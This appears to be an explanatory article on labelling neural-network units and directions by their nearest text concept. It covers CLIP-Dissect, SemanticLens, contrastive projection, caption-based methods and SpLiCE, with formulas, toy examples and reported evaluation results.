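# When naming a neural network's internal representations by the nearest text concept gives trustworthy explanations

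## How a representation is named by its nearest text concept

Nearest-concept labelling is a family of methods for explaining the inside of a neural network. Each method compares an internal part of the network with a list of words or phrases and assigns the closest one as a description. A network computes its output through long lists of intermediate numbers. Training fixes what those numbers respond to, without an engineer writing down their meaning, and interpretability research tries to recover that meaning afterwards. Choosing names from a list is one of the easiest ways to attempt this, since a program can label every part of a large network without a person looking at any of them. Labels such as "wolf" for one neuron and "freezer" for another look like explanations, but how much they explain depends on what kind of closeness the method measures and which words are on the list.

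### Units, directions and embeddings

An activation is the number or vector that a part of a network produces for a given input. The smallest such part is the neuron, which produces a single number. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation, which is that a layer may encode many more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. They treat this as a hypothesis because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with room for every concept.

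Directions offer a way around the problem. If a layer has 768 neurons, its activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space which need not line up with any single neuron. Researchers read the strength of a concept from how far the activation $h$ extends along the direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that finds such directions in bulk. It learns a large set of them, $d_1, d_2, \dots$, and rewrites each activation as a sum

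$$h \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots$$

in which nearly all the strengths $z_i$ are zero for any one input. Each learned direction is a feature. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put neurons, directions and SAE features under one heading: a unit is anything in the network that yields one number per input.

An embedding is the vector by which a model represents an image or a text. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is their cosine similarity,

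$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths.

For images, the shared space usually comes from CLIP, a model with an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Each training step raised the cosine similarity of the true pairs in a batch and lowered that of the mismatched pairs. Because this trains the model to score the right caption above the others in the batch, the ranking of candidates means more than the raw value of any one similarity.

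Language models need no second encoder. In a transformer, the architecture behind most of them, every layer reads from and adds to a running vector at each text position, the residual stream. The unembedding is the matrix $W_U$ that turns the last residual-stream vector into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. Since the matrix holds one vector per token, it can double as a list of candidate labels. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, write the step for a feature with vector $v$ as

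$$w = W_U \, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(v),$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before the unembedding. The largest entries of $w$ mark the tokens that the feature promotes. (The logit lens applies the same matrix to whole activations at intermediate layers.) These scores are inner products and not cosines, so a token with a long vector can outrank one that points more nearly the same way as the feature.

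### The recipe

Labelling from a fixed concept list goes back to *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which compared the image regions where each unit of a vision network fired most strongly with annotations for 1,197 concepts. It labelled each unit with the concept that overlapped most with those regions, provided the overlap exceeded 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Later methods mostly swapped the annotations for embeddings. The procedure still has four steps:

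1. Summarise the unit, either as a vector or as an activation profile, the list of its activations over a probing dataset.
2. Choose a vocabulary $C$ of candidate words or phrases.
3. Put every candidate into the same form as the unit and score how similar the two are.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest score.

In the notation of Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, with $f$ for the unit, this is

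$$\hat{c} = \underset{c \in C}{\arg\max} \; \mathrm{sim}(f, c),$$

where "arg max" stands for the candidate at which the score is greatest. The methods differ in what they put in for $\mathrm{sim}$ and for $C$. CLIP-Dissect, for instance, compares a neuron's activation profile with CLIP's scores for the same images, while concept bottleneck models start from the names and build a classifier on the scores.

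In a three-dimensional toy example, the words "dog", "wolf" and "car" are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the unit is the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. Its cosine similarities with them are 0.6, 0.8 and 0, so the method names it "wolf". If "wolf" is removed from the list, the method names the same unit "dog", at 0.6, and nothing in the output shows that a closer word is missing. If "dog" is removed too, the name becomes "car", at a similarity of 0.

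Even the full list may have lacked the best word. If we add "canine" halfway between dog and wolf, at about (0.71, 0.71, 0), it has the highest score, 0.99. So the original "wolf" was also a substitute, though a closer one.

The same thing happens in real networks. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, looked at a neuron in a vision network that seemed to them to represent shops or shop windows. Their concept list, taken from the annotated image collection ADE20K, had neither term, and the procedure returned "trade name, brand name" with an overlap score of 0.093. When they added the missing terms, the new concepts appeared in the explanation and the score rose. They found the problem by looking at the images. The substitute's score would have passed a minimum overlap of 0.04, like the one in *Network Dissection*.

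Step 4 has no option for "none of these", so some researchers add one. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in vision transformers with the 20,000 most common English words. They kept a label only if its score was above the mean for its layer, which left roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in each layer they examined. The original CLIP-Dissect paper suggested a fixed cutoff of 0.16, but scores shift with the word list and the images, and a cutoff relative to the layer adapts to that. However, a relative cutoff compares neurons only with one another, so it would keep some labels even in a layer where every label was poor. This could matter in practice, since Dorszewski and colleagues cite a user study of CLIP-Dissect in which some 20–30% of neurons had no simple label.

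In language models too, a representation can have a nearest word without having a meaning that a word could express. Every SAE feature has a top-scoring token, whether or not its top tokens form a coherent group such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how often the top tokens form such a group. They counted a feature as coherent if its top ten tokens resembled one another in spelling and in embedding, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, about 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in the larger Gemma-2-9B met these criteria. The percentages depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one chosen layer, but a language model's judgments mostly matched the resulting split.

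### Three claims in one word

Suppose the winning label is a good one. It is still a bare word, and a reader can take it as any of three claims about the unit:

- what makes the unit fire: inputs with this concept produce high activations;
- what information the activation holds: from its value, one could tell whether the concept is present;
- what the unit causes downstream: raising or lowering it changes the model's later computation or output in ways tied to the concept.

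Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a language model feature whose inputs and effect on the output suggest different labels. The feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but it promotes the concept of war in the output. These findings are consistent, since the feature pushes the model towards phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but either label alone would be misleading. The label "business competition" leaves out the feature's effect, while someone who used the label "war" to find text about armed conflict would mainly find text about business.

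An SAE feature can be named in two ways because it consists of two vectors. The encoder vector reads the residual stream and determines whether the feature fires, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the stream when it does. Liu and Deng compared encoder vectors with the model's input-token embeddings and decoder vectors with its unembedding. The two comparisons gave similar results in the Gemma-2 models, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but differed sharply in Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices. In Llama, features with coherent input tokens were common in the earliest layers and almost absent after the first third of the network, whereas features with coherent output tokens were nearly absent at the start and made up more than half of the final layer. Naming the early Llama features through the unembedding would therefore give every feature a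 label, but hardly any of the labels would be backed by a coherent group of tokens.

The claim that an activation carries information about a concept is easy to confuse with claims about what causes the activation or how later layers use it. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that responds to markings particular to one hospital. If that hospital treats more patients with opaque lungs, the neuron's activation does carry information about opacity, and a statistical test on those scans would confirm it. But the label is still wrong about what makes the neuron fire, and the correlation would vanish on scans from elsewhere. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can also contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, so finding information about a concept in an activation does not show that the model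 uses it.

A label taken from the unembedding comes closest to a claim about a feature's downstream effect, but it is a prediction from the weights and needs to be tested experimentally. Liu and Deng switched off features with coherent tokens on the prompts where those features fired most strongly, and measured the change in the model's score for each feature's top token. The change was larger than for a comparable feature without coherent tokens in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. This supports reading such labels causally for the minority of features that have a coherent group of tokens.

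### Four questions that decide trust

Naming a unit by its nearest text concept only makes sense if the two are comparable. CLIP's training makes the outputs of its two encoders comparable, but the activations of a neuron in some other network live in an unrelated space, so a cosine between them and CLIP's text embeddings would be meaningless. Activation profiles solve this by turning both the unit and the word into lists of scores over the same inputs, but the label then depends on those inputs. When La Rosa and Gilpin probed a bird-species classifier with the everyday scenes of ADE20K, the best-matching concepts for its strongest activations included "pool table" and "car". In language models, comparability may depend on the layer. The unembedding was made for the last layer, and Barez and colleagues note that intermediate layers may organise information differently.

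Is the right concept in the vocabulary? More data cannot make up for a missing word. Yan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the chosen label's true similarity to the unit falls short of the best available by at most $2r$. When similarity means the share of inputs on which unit and concept agree,

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2|D|}},$$

with $|C|$ candidates and a probing dataset of $|D|$ independently drawn inputs. For 20,000 words, 50,000 images and 95% confidence, $2r$ comes to about 0.023, which is reassuringly small. But "best available" means best on the list. In the toy example, a perfect measurement with "wolf" deleted would still return "dog". Some concepts may be out of reach of any list, since networks can represent things for which people have no word.

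A label is more trustworthy when its concept clearly outscores both the runner-up and a meaningless word. If two candidates score almost the same, a slightly different probing dataset could reverse their order. Yan and colleagues therefore propose resampling the dataset many times, repeating the labelling, and reporting a set of labels instead of one. They guarantee that this set contains the right concept, assuming that the concept is on the candidate list and outscores every other candidate by a fixed margin.

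Chance alone also produces some similarity between a direction and its nearest concept. In a 512-dimensional space, a random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.18 with the nearest of 20,000 random vectors, because there are so many to choose from. Real text embeddings are less evenly spread, so this baseline has to be measured, for example by labelling random directions or adding nonsense words to the list. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared SAE features from trained language models with features from models with random weights, and found similar scores for how well written explanations fitted the features. Those explanations were free text rather than words from a list, but the result shows why such a control matters, since even an untrained network can evidently yield plausible descriptions with decent scores.

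A label can be tested by whether it predicts how a unit responds to new inputs and what happens when the unit is changed. A label chosen because it fits one set of images will fit those images, so Oikarinen and colleagues insist that the test data be separate from the data that produced the label. Testing a claim about what the unit causes also requires changing the unit and observing the output. A label that passes one of these tests can still fail the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran both kinds of test on thousands of units in four language models. Descriptions drawn from the inputs that activate a unit were generally better at predicting its response to new inputs, while descriptions drawn from output tokens were better at predicting the effect of amplifying the unit, often by wide margins.

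## Labelling vision neurons with CLIP

A neuron in an ordinary image classifier doesn't share an embedding space with CLIP's text, so a labelling method has to link the two through images. CLIP-Dissect uses the neuron's activations across all the images, while SemanticLens takes only the images that activate the neuron most and finds the text closest to their average embedding.

### CLIP-Dissect

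Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, set out to label neurons without the annotated images that *Network Dissection* needs. Their method takes a network, a set of $N$ unlabelled images and a list of $M$ words, and proceeds as follows:

1. CLIP embeds every image and every word. The inner products form an $N \times M$ score matrix with entries $P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$, where $I_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $T_j$ that of word $j$. Each column of the matrix is one word's profile over the images.
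2. The network under study processes the same images. A neuron here is a channel that produces a grid of activations for each image, and averaging the grid gives the one number per image that goes into its activation profile.
3. The word whose column is most similar to the activation profile becomes the label.

The choice of similarity function greatly affects how often the labels are correct. Oikarinen and Weng compared four functions on the output neurons of ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Each output neuron stands for one class, so the class name is the right answer. They used ImageNet images as probes and the class names as the word list. Cosine similarity picked the exact name for 15.9% of the neurons, while the function they settled on, soft weighted pointwise mutual information (SoftWPMI), did so for 95.0%. They suspect that cosine similarity gives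 too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

SoftWPMI measures how much better a word $t$ fits the images that strongly activate neuron $k$ than it fits the images of neurons in general:

$$\mathrm{sim}(t, k) = \sum_{x} \log\bigl[1 + w_k(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\bigr] - \lambda \log p(t).$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP gives to the word $t$ when it classifies image $x$ using the word list. The weight $w_k(x)$ is the estimated chance that $x$ belongs among the neuron's strongly activating images. An image with weight 1 contributes $\log p(t \mid x)$, which is very negative if the word fits the image badly, while an image with weight 0 contributes nothing. The last term lowers the score of words that would fit almost any neuron in the layer, and $\lambda$ controls the size of this penalty.

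The 95% accuracy depends on favourable conditions. When Oikarinen and Weng probed the same neurons with CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images of other things, accuracy fell to 46.2%. On a network that classifies scenes, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 58% of the output neurons whose class name was on the list, against 44% for *Network Dissection*. The word list also matters. Replacing the ImageNet class names with 20,000 common English words lowered the average similarity between label and class name, as measured by a separate sentence-embedding model, from 0.97 to 0.53.

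Output neurons are also the easiest to name, because training pushes each of them to respond to a single named class, which it doesn't do for hidden neurons. In Oikarinen and Weng's own evaluation of 500 randomly chosen neurons, the label was a good match for 65.5% on average. The method probably became popular as much for its speed as for its accuracy, since it labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in about four minutes.

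### SemanticLens

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, turn each neuron into a single point in the embedding space of a CLIP-type model. They collect the images that activate the neuron most, usually 30, and crop each one to the part that the activation depends on. They then embed the crops and average the results. If $\phi$ is the embedding function and $E_k$ the set of crops for neuron $k$, the neuron's vector is

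$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|} \sum_{x \in E_k} \phi(x).$$

A candidate label's score is its cosine similarity with $\vartheta_k$ minus the cosine similarity between $\vartheta_k$ and an empty caption template such as "an image of". Subtracting this baseline removes the similarity that any caption would have. If no candidate scores above a threshold, the neuron stays unlabelled.

Because each neuron is now represented by a vector, a user can also search the network with a phrase. Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet-50 for "person" and found a neuron for people with dark skin, which the network used when it classified images as "steel drum". A search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to text printed over photographs.

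To compare labelling methods, Dreyer and colleagues generated 40 images of each candidate concept and measured how strongly the neuron responded to the images of its assigned label. They rescaled the result so that the worst candidate on the list scores 0 and the best scores 1. On 200 neurons from the last feature layer of ResNet-50, with ImageNet class names as candidates, SemanticLens averaged 0.75, CLIP-Dissect 0.71 and random labels 0.06. With a longer list of parts, colours and textures, CLIP-Dissect scored higher than SemanticLens, 0.49 to 0.45. On the same list in VGG13, an older type of network, it led by 0.54 to 0.39. Dreyer and colleagues think this is because CLIP-Dissect gives less weight to images that activate the neuron less, while SemanticLens counts every top image equally. The weighting probably filters out some noise when a neuron's top images are varied.

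### CLIP as an outside annotator

Both designs use only the labelled network's activations. The meaning of the label comes entirely from CLIP, which Dreyer and colleagues call a "semantic expert". The label therefore describes a set of images as CLIP embeds them, but the labelled network may group those images by different criteria.

Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron in one ResNet-50 that responds to a mop-like texture. The network uses it to recognise both mops and Komondors, dogs with a white corded coat. Grouping these images by texture is efficient for a classifier, but CLIP learned from captions, which seldom describe dogs and mops in the same words. The average of CLIP's embeddings for both kinds of image could end up near "dog", "mop" or something in between, none of which names the texture. Conversely, Dreyer and colleagues note that the stripes of a zebra and a striped boarfish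 are close in meaning but may play very different roles in a network that has to tell the two animals apart.

Labelling the same network with a different CLIP model changes the labels. In the test with generated images, SemanticLens's average score across five networks and three word lists was 0.54 with Mobile-CLIP, 0.52 with the original CLIP and 0.49 with a version trained on LAION, an open collection of captioned images.

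CLIP-Dissect can sometimes name a neuron correctly from images that don't show the neuron's concept. Oikarinen and Weng used CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, as the probe images and still got the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. For two heron neurons, the evidence consisted of pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This can only work if CLIP's scores for a concept and the classifier neuron's activations rise and fall together on images without that concept. They evidently did for some neurons, but most of the dog and bird neurons were labelled incorrectly.

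The model that assigns the labels also has to suit the subject. Oikarinen and Weng warn that their method may fail on networks for specialised material such as astronomical images. When Dreyer and colleagues audited a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, they therefore used a CLIP model trained on skin lesions. Using its labels, they found neurons for rulers, reddened skin and blue plasters, none of which should affect a diagnosis. They removed the 40 neurons with such labels, out of 512 in the last feature layer, but the network remained highly sensitive to these artefacts. Adding a red tint still lowered its accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20%, and only retraining reduced the problem much. So the labels had revealed a real fault but had not identified every neuron behind it. This would happen if some neurons respond to redness even though CLIP does not identify it as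 the main feature of their top images.

### The co-occurrence error

The images that activate a neuron most strongly often share features besides the one it responds to. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons, which may get the label "cat" if the cartons in the probing dataset often have cats in them. They found a similar case in an SAE feature that responds to spiderwebs. Almost all of its top images also showed a spider, and existing methods chose labels such as "spider" and "garden spider". However, the fifth-strongest image was a web with no spider, and generated pictures of spiders did not activate the feature strongly.

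SemanticLens can make this error because it uses only the top images, and averaging them preserves whatever they share. Cropping helps when the two things are in different parts of the picture, but a crop of a web will usually include the spider in the middle.

SoftWPMI makes hardly any use of any images of spiders without webs, even though CLIP-Dissect records activations on all the probing images. If a spider on a leaf leaves the unit inactive, its weight $w_k(x)$ is near 0, so it adds almost nothing to the sum and cannot count against the word "spider". Collecting more top images does not help if they also contain spiders. The missing evidence is in images that look similar to the top images but do not activate the unit.

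### Contrastive Semantic Projection

Bouanani and colleagues build this evidence into SemanticLens. For each top image $x^+$ they look for a contrast image $x^-$, the most similar image in CLIP's embedding space among those that activate the unit less than its average $\mu$:

$$x^- = \underset{x:\; a(x) < \mu}{\arg\max}\; \phi(x^+) \cdot \phi(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$. For a carton neuron, the contrast to a cat in a carton might be a cat on a sofa. An earlier method, FALCON, also used contrast images, but it simply deleted any word that described them. Bouanani and colleagues object that a word can be partly relevant, and subtract from the embedding instead:

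$$v(\gamma) = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\bigl(\phi(x^+) \cdot \phi(x^-)\bigr)\,\phi(x^-).$$

All embeddings have length 1, so the inner product in the brackets is the component of the top image's embedding along the contrast image's embedding. The number $\gamma$ sets how much of this component to remove, from none at $\gamma = 0$ to all of it at $\gamma = 1$. The method then adds up the adjusted vectors of all the top images, weighted by how strongly each image activates the unit, and picks the text whose embedding has the largest inner product with the total.

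Suppose that "carton" is at (1, 0), "cat" is at (0, 1) and the embedding of the top image is (0.6, 0.8). Without subtraction the label is "cat", which scores 0.8 against 0.6 for "carton". If the contrast image is a pure cat at (0, 1), its inner product with the top image is 0.8 and the adjusted vector is $(0.6,\ 0.8 - 0.8\gamma)$. The label is therefore "carton" for any $\gamma$ above 0.25. At $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, the adjusted vector is (0.6, 0.4).

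The trouble starts when the thing subtracted is part of what the unit responds to. Let us add the phrase "cat in carton" to the list, halfway between the two words at about (0.71, 0.71). The scores are now:

| $\gamma$ | Adjusted vector | "carton" | "cat" | "cat in carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.42 |

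If the unit responds only when a cat and a carton appear together, the correct label scores highest when $\gamma$ is 0 or 0.5, but full subtraction replaces it with "carton". If the unit responds to any carton, full subtraction gives the correct label and 0.5 gives the wrong one. The two units have the same top image. They also have the same contrast image, because a plain cat activates neither unit and is closer to the top image than a plain carton is. No value of $\gamma$ can therefore be right for both. Telling the units apart would take more images, such as an empty carton, which would strongly activate only the second unit.

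Bouanani and colleagues report an error of this kind. The top images of one SAE feature showed elephants, and the contrast images showed other animals from the same habitat. Full subtraction removed most of the information that an elephant is an animal, and the label became "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the label was "African elephant".

### Results on ResNets and SAE features

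For their main test, Bouanani and colleagues took the 200 most active units from each of two ResNets and two SAEs trained on a CLIP model. They used 30 top images per unit and a list of ImageNet-21k class names. As in the earlier test by Dreyer and colleagues, they used an image generator to make pictures of each label. The score is the unit's mean activation on these pictures as a percentage of its highest activation on the probing dataset.

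| Units | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens | Projection, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Projection, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.1 | 28.2 | 31.2 | 34.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 36.2 | 35.3 | 37.4 | 37.1 |
| SAE (Top-K) | 53.2 | 50.4 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| SAE (standard) | 33.4 | 29.0 | 32.3 | 34.7 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 to 2.2 points, so the gain on ResNet-101, taken by itself, could be due to chance. But a paired test over all 800 units shows a clear advantage over CLIP-Dissect ($p \approx 3 \times 10^{-5}$) and a clearer one over SemanticLens.

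Subtracting the projection appears to be responsible for the improvement. On ResNet-50 the score rises steadily from 28.2 at $\gamma = 0$ to 34.4 at $\gamma = 1$, while subtracting the average contrast embedding from the average top embedding gives only 28.4. In the carton example, this plain subtraction would leave (0.6, −0.2), which rewards labels for being unlike a cat, whereas subtracting the projection reduces the cat component only to zero.

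The advantage is smaller on real photographs, where Bouanani and colleagues measured the correlation between a unit's activations and the scores that a separate image–text model gave to its label. Full projection reached 24.2%, barely above CLIP-Dissect's 23.7%. Linear Explanations, a method that fits a unit's whole range of activations, did best at 27.6%. Projection thus seems best at naming what activates a unit most strongly, but that name may not describe the unit's weaker responses.

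Better candidate labels also helped. Bouanani and colleagues showed a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images) nine top images of a unit and asked for three labels. For 200 SAE features, 390 of the 600 labels were different. When the model also saw nine contrast images and had to name what those images lacked, the number rose to 529. In the main test, adding labels made from top images alone to the word list raised the generated-picture scores by 8% on average across the labelling methods, and adding labels made with contrast images raised them by 10%. For one ResNet-101 neuron that responded to green playing areas, the closest label available had been "miniature golf", and the new list offered "green court".

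Half of the tested units come from a CLIP model, so for those units the annotator is closely related to the network it labels. The two ResNets are a better test of labelling an unrelated network. In these networks, the pictures for the labels found by full projection activated the units to only 34–37% of their maximum. The labels may still be right, since a unit's highest activation in a large dataset is an extreme value, but much better labels could exist.

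### The melanoma case study

Skin images are harder to label because they all look alike to a non-specialist. Bouanani and colleagues trained an SAE on a CLIP model for skin lesions and labelled 64 of its features, using 16 top images and 16 contrast images for each. The basic word list had only eight diagnoses. GPT-5.2 proposed further labels because the smaller models from the first experiment gave generic descriptions with no medical content. The image generators were not useful here, so the only score is the correlation between a feature's activations and a separate dermatology model's ratings.

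With the eight diagnoses alone, full projection did worst, at 12.2% against 21.5% for CLIP-Dissect and 18.3% for SemanticLens, because the contrast images were too similar to the top images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. For a pair at that similarity, full projection leaves a vector of length 0.28, whose cosine similarity with the original embedding is also 0.28. The method then mostly names the small difference between two nearly identical images. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the adjusted vector keeps a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original.

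The milder setting did better once the list included labels proposed with the help of contrast images. It scored 25.3%, compared with 22.9% for CLIP-Dissect and 21.6% for full projection. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect is about the size of either score's standard error, so 64 features are too few to show that it is the better method.

The top images of one feature were close-ups taken with a technique for examining hair and scalp, and several methods labelled the feature "trichoscopic close-up". The contrast images were taken with the same technique, so the technique could not explain why the feature activated. Only projection produced the label "longitudinal nail streaks", which describes a sign on the body rather than the imaging technique. That difference would matter to a doctor, but Bouanani and colleagues did not have dermatologists check the labels, and they say such checks are needed.

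The best value of $\gamma$ was close to 1 for ordinary photographs and around 0.5 for skin images. How to choose it in advance is an open question, and a user auditing a new medical network has no known right answers to tune it on.

### Captioning instead of choosing from a list

A third group of methods writes a description of the top images and so needs no fixed vocabulary. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced MILAN in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. It describes the 15 images that most activate a neuron, with the active regions marked. They trained it on 60,000 human-written descriptions of 20,000 units. Like SoftWPMI, MILAN looks for a description that is probable given the marked regions but improbable for neurons in general. It can produce phrases that ordinary word lists lack, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". It also makes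 mistakes on unfamiliar material, and once called brass instruments noodle dishes. Sometimes it makes the co-occurrence error too, describing the surroundings instead of the marked region.

Describe-and-Dissect, introduced by Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, uses ready-made models. One model captions each top image, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws ten pictures of each candidate, and the method prefers candidates whose pictures activate the neuron strongly. This gives some protection against wrong labels, since pictures of cats should barely activate a carton neuron. But the candidates all come from captions of the top images, so if all five mention cats, the method never tests "carton". The final score also rewards candidates whose pictures resemble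 the top images in CLIP's space, which favours "cat".

Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate descriptions of 800 ResNet-50 neurons from 1 to 5. Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15, CLIP-Dissect 3.67 and MILAN 3.21. These ratings are good evidence that free descriptions summarise the top images better than single words do. They are much weaker evidence about what the neurons respond to, because the raters saw only the ten images that activated each neuron most. If all ten showed cats in cartons, for example, a rater could not tell whether the neuron responded to the cartons rather than the cats.

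## Naming directions inside CLIP's shared image and text space

CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens need images to connect a unit to a word because the unit belongs to a network other than CLIP. A direction in CLIP's own embedding space can be compared directly with the text embedding of a word such as "dog" by computing their cosine similarity. The most similar word correctly names the direction only if a concept has roughly the same direction in CLIP's image embeddings as in its text embeddings.

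### Discover-then-Name

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE on CLIP's embeddings of CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. When feature $k$ fires, it adds its decoder vector $p_k$ to the reconstructed embedding. If the feature stands for a single concept, $p_k$ should resemble the embedding of an image containing only that concept. CLIP's training pulls such an embedding towards that of the matching caption, so Rao and colleagues name the feature after the word whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with $p_k$. They choose from the 20,000 most common English words and use no images in this step.

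Many of the names fit well. For instance, the images from four datasets that most activated the feature named "asleep" showed sleeping animals of different species. Rao and colleagues picked such examples from features with a high cosine similarity to their label, so they also ran a user study on features with high, intermediate and low similarity. Participants judged whether a feature's top images shared a concept and, if so, whether the name described it. Features closer to their label had more consistent images, and their names tended to be more accurate. Some features had consistent images but a poor name, which may be because the word list lacked a better one. When "bridge" was removed from the list, two bridge features became "prague" and "lisbon".

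The SAE features also did better than CLIP's own neurons labelled with CLIP-Dissect. However, this comparison changes both the units and the naming method. It shows that SAE features are easier to name than neurons, but not whether direct comparison with text names a given unit better than an activation profile does.

### SpLiCE

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) fixes the directions in advance instead of learning them. Its dictionary consists of the text embeddings of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, chosen by frequency from the captions of a large web dataset. SpLiCE rewrites each image embedding as a sum of a few of these vectors, usually 5 to 20, so it explains single activations rather than units.

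The method works as follows:

1. Subtract the average image embedding $\mu_I$ from the image's embedding and rescale the result to length 1. Call this vector $z$. Bhalla and colleagues estimate $\mu_I$ on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions and annotated objects.
2. Subtract the average embedding of the dictionary from each word's embedding, rescale again, and collect the results as the columns of a matrix $C$.
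3. Find the weights $w$ that minimise
$$\lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1, \qquad w \ge 0.$$

The first term measures how badly the words reconstruct the image. The second is a constant times the sum of the weights, and it pushes most weights to zero. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because most concepts have no meaningful opposite. They found that even antonyms do not point in opposite directions in CLIP's space.

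Such a decomposition can expose patterns in a dataset without any labels. In the "woman" class of CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts. Bhalla and colleagues looked through the 600 images and found at least 70 that showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. Removing a word can also have a fairly specific effect. When they set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for a set of celebrity portraits, accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

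Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions, which they present as idealisations, that together would guarantee such a decomposition: images contain few concepts, CLIP's embeddings depend only on concepts, the embeddings are linear in those concepts, and the image and text encoders give the same vector for the same concepts. To check linearity, they placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and approximated the combined image's embedding with a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. On ImageNet, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to the 0.5 each of a plain average, and the weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the combined image's actual embedding.

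The last condition fails without the centring in steps 1 and 2. Omitting it worsened zero-shot accuracy, reconstruction and agreement with human captions. In zero-shot classification, the classifier picks the class whose name has the text embedding most similar to the image embedding. Even with centring, the words preserve much of the zero-shot accuracy but reconstruct the original embeddings poorly, often no better than a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the poor reconstruction to non-semantic content such as lighting and camera angle, which words are not meant to capture. But zero-shot classification compares images with text, so it only tests the part of an image embedding that lines up with text. The results would be the same if images encoded some concepts along directions that no word embedding shares.

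### What centring can and cannot repair

The modality gap is the separation of image and text embeddings into different regions of CLIP's space. Bhalla and colleagues found that two images, or two captions, typically have a clearly positive cosine similarity, while an image and a caption have one closer to zero. Whether the gap matters for naming depends on what it consists of.

We can write the text embedding of word $c$ as $t_c = \mu_T + u_c$, where $\mu_T$ is the centre of all text embeddings and $u_c$ is the word's own offset from it. For a direction $d$ that we want to name,

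$$d \cdot t_c = d \cdot \mu_T + d \cdot u_c.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect how the words rank. CLIP's text embeddings all have length 1, so ranking words by this inner product is the same as ranking them by cosine similarity. The text centre is therefore harmless if we use only the ranking.

The term $d \cdot \mu_T$ makes the absolute score hard to interpret. Suppose two directions each have a best word with $d \cdot u_c = 0.3$, but $d \cdot \mu_T$ is −0.2 for one direction and 0.1 for the other. The labels then score 0.1 and 0.4, though they fit equally well relative to the other words. A fixed cutoff of 0.2 would reject the first label and keep the second. Rao and colleagues sorted their features by similarities that include the same term, so some of the variation in those similarities is unrelated to the chosen word.

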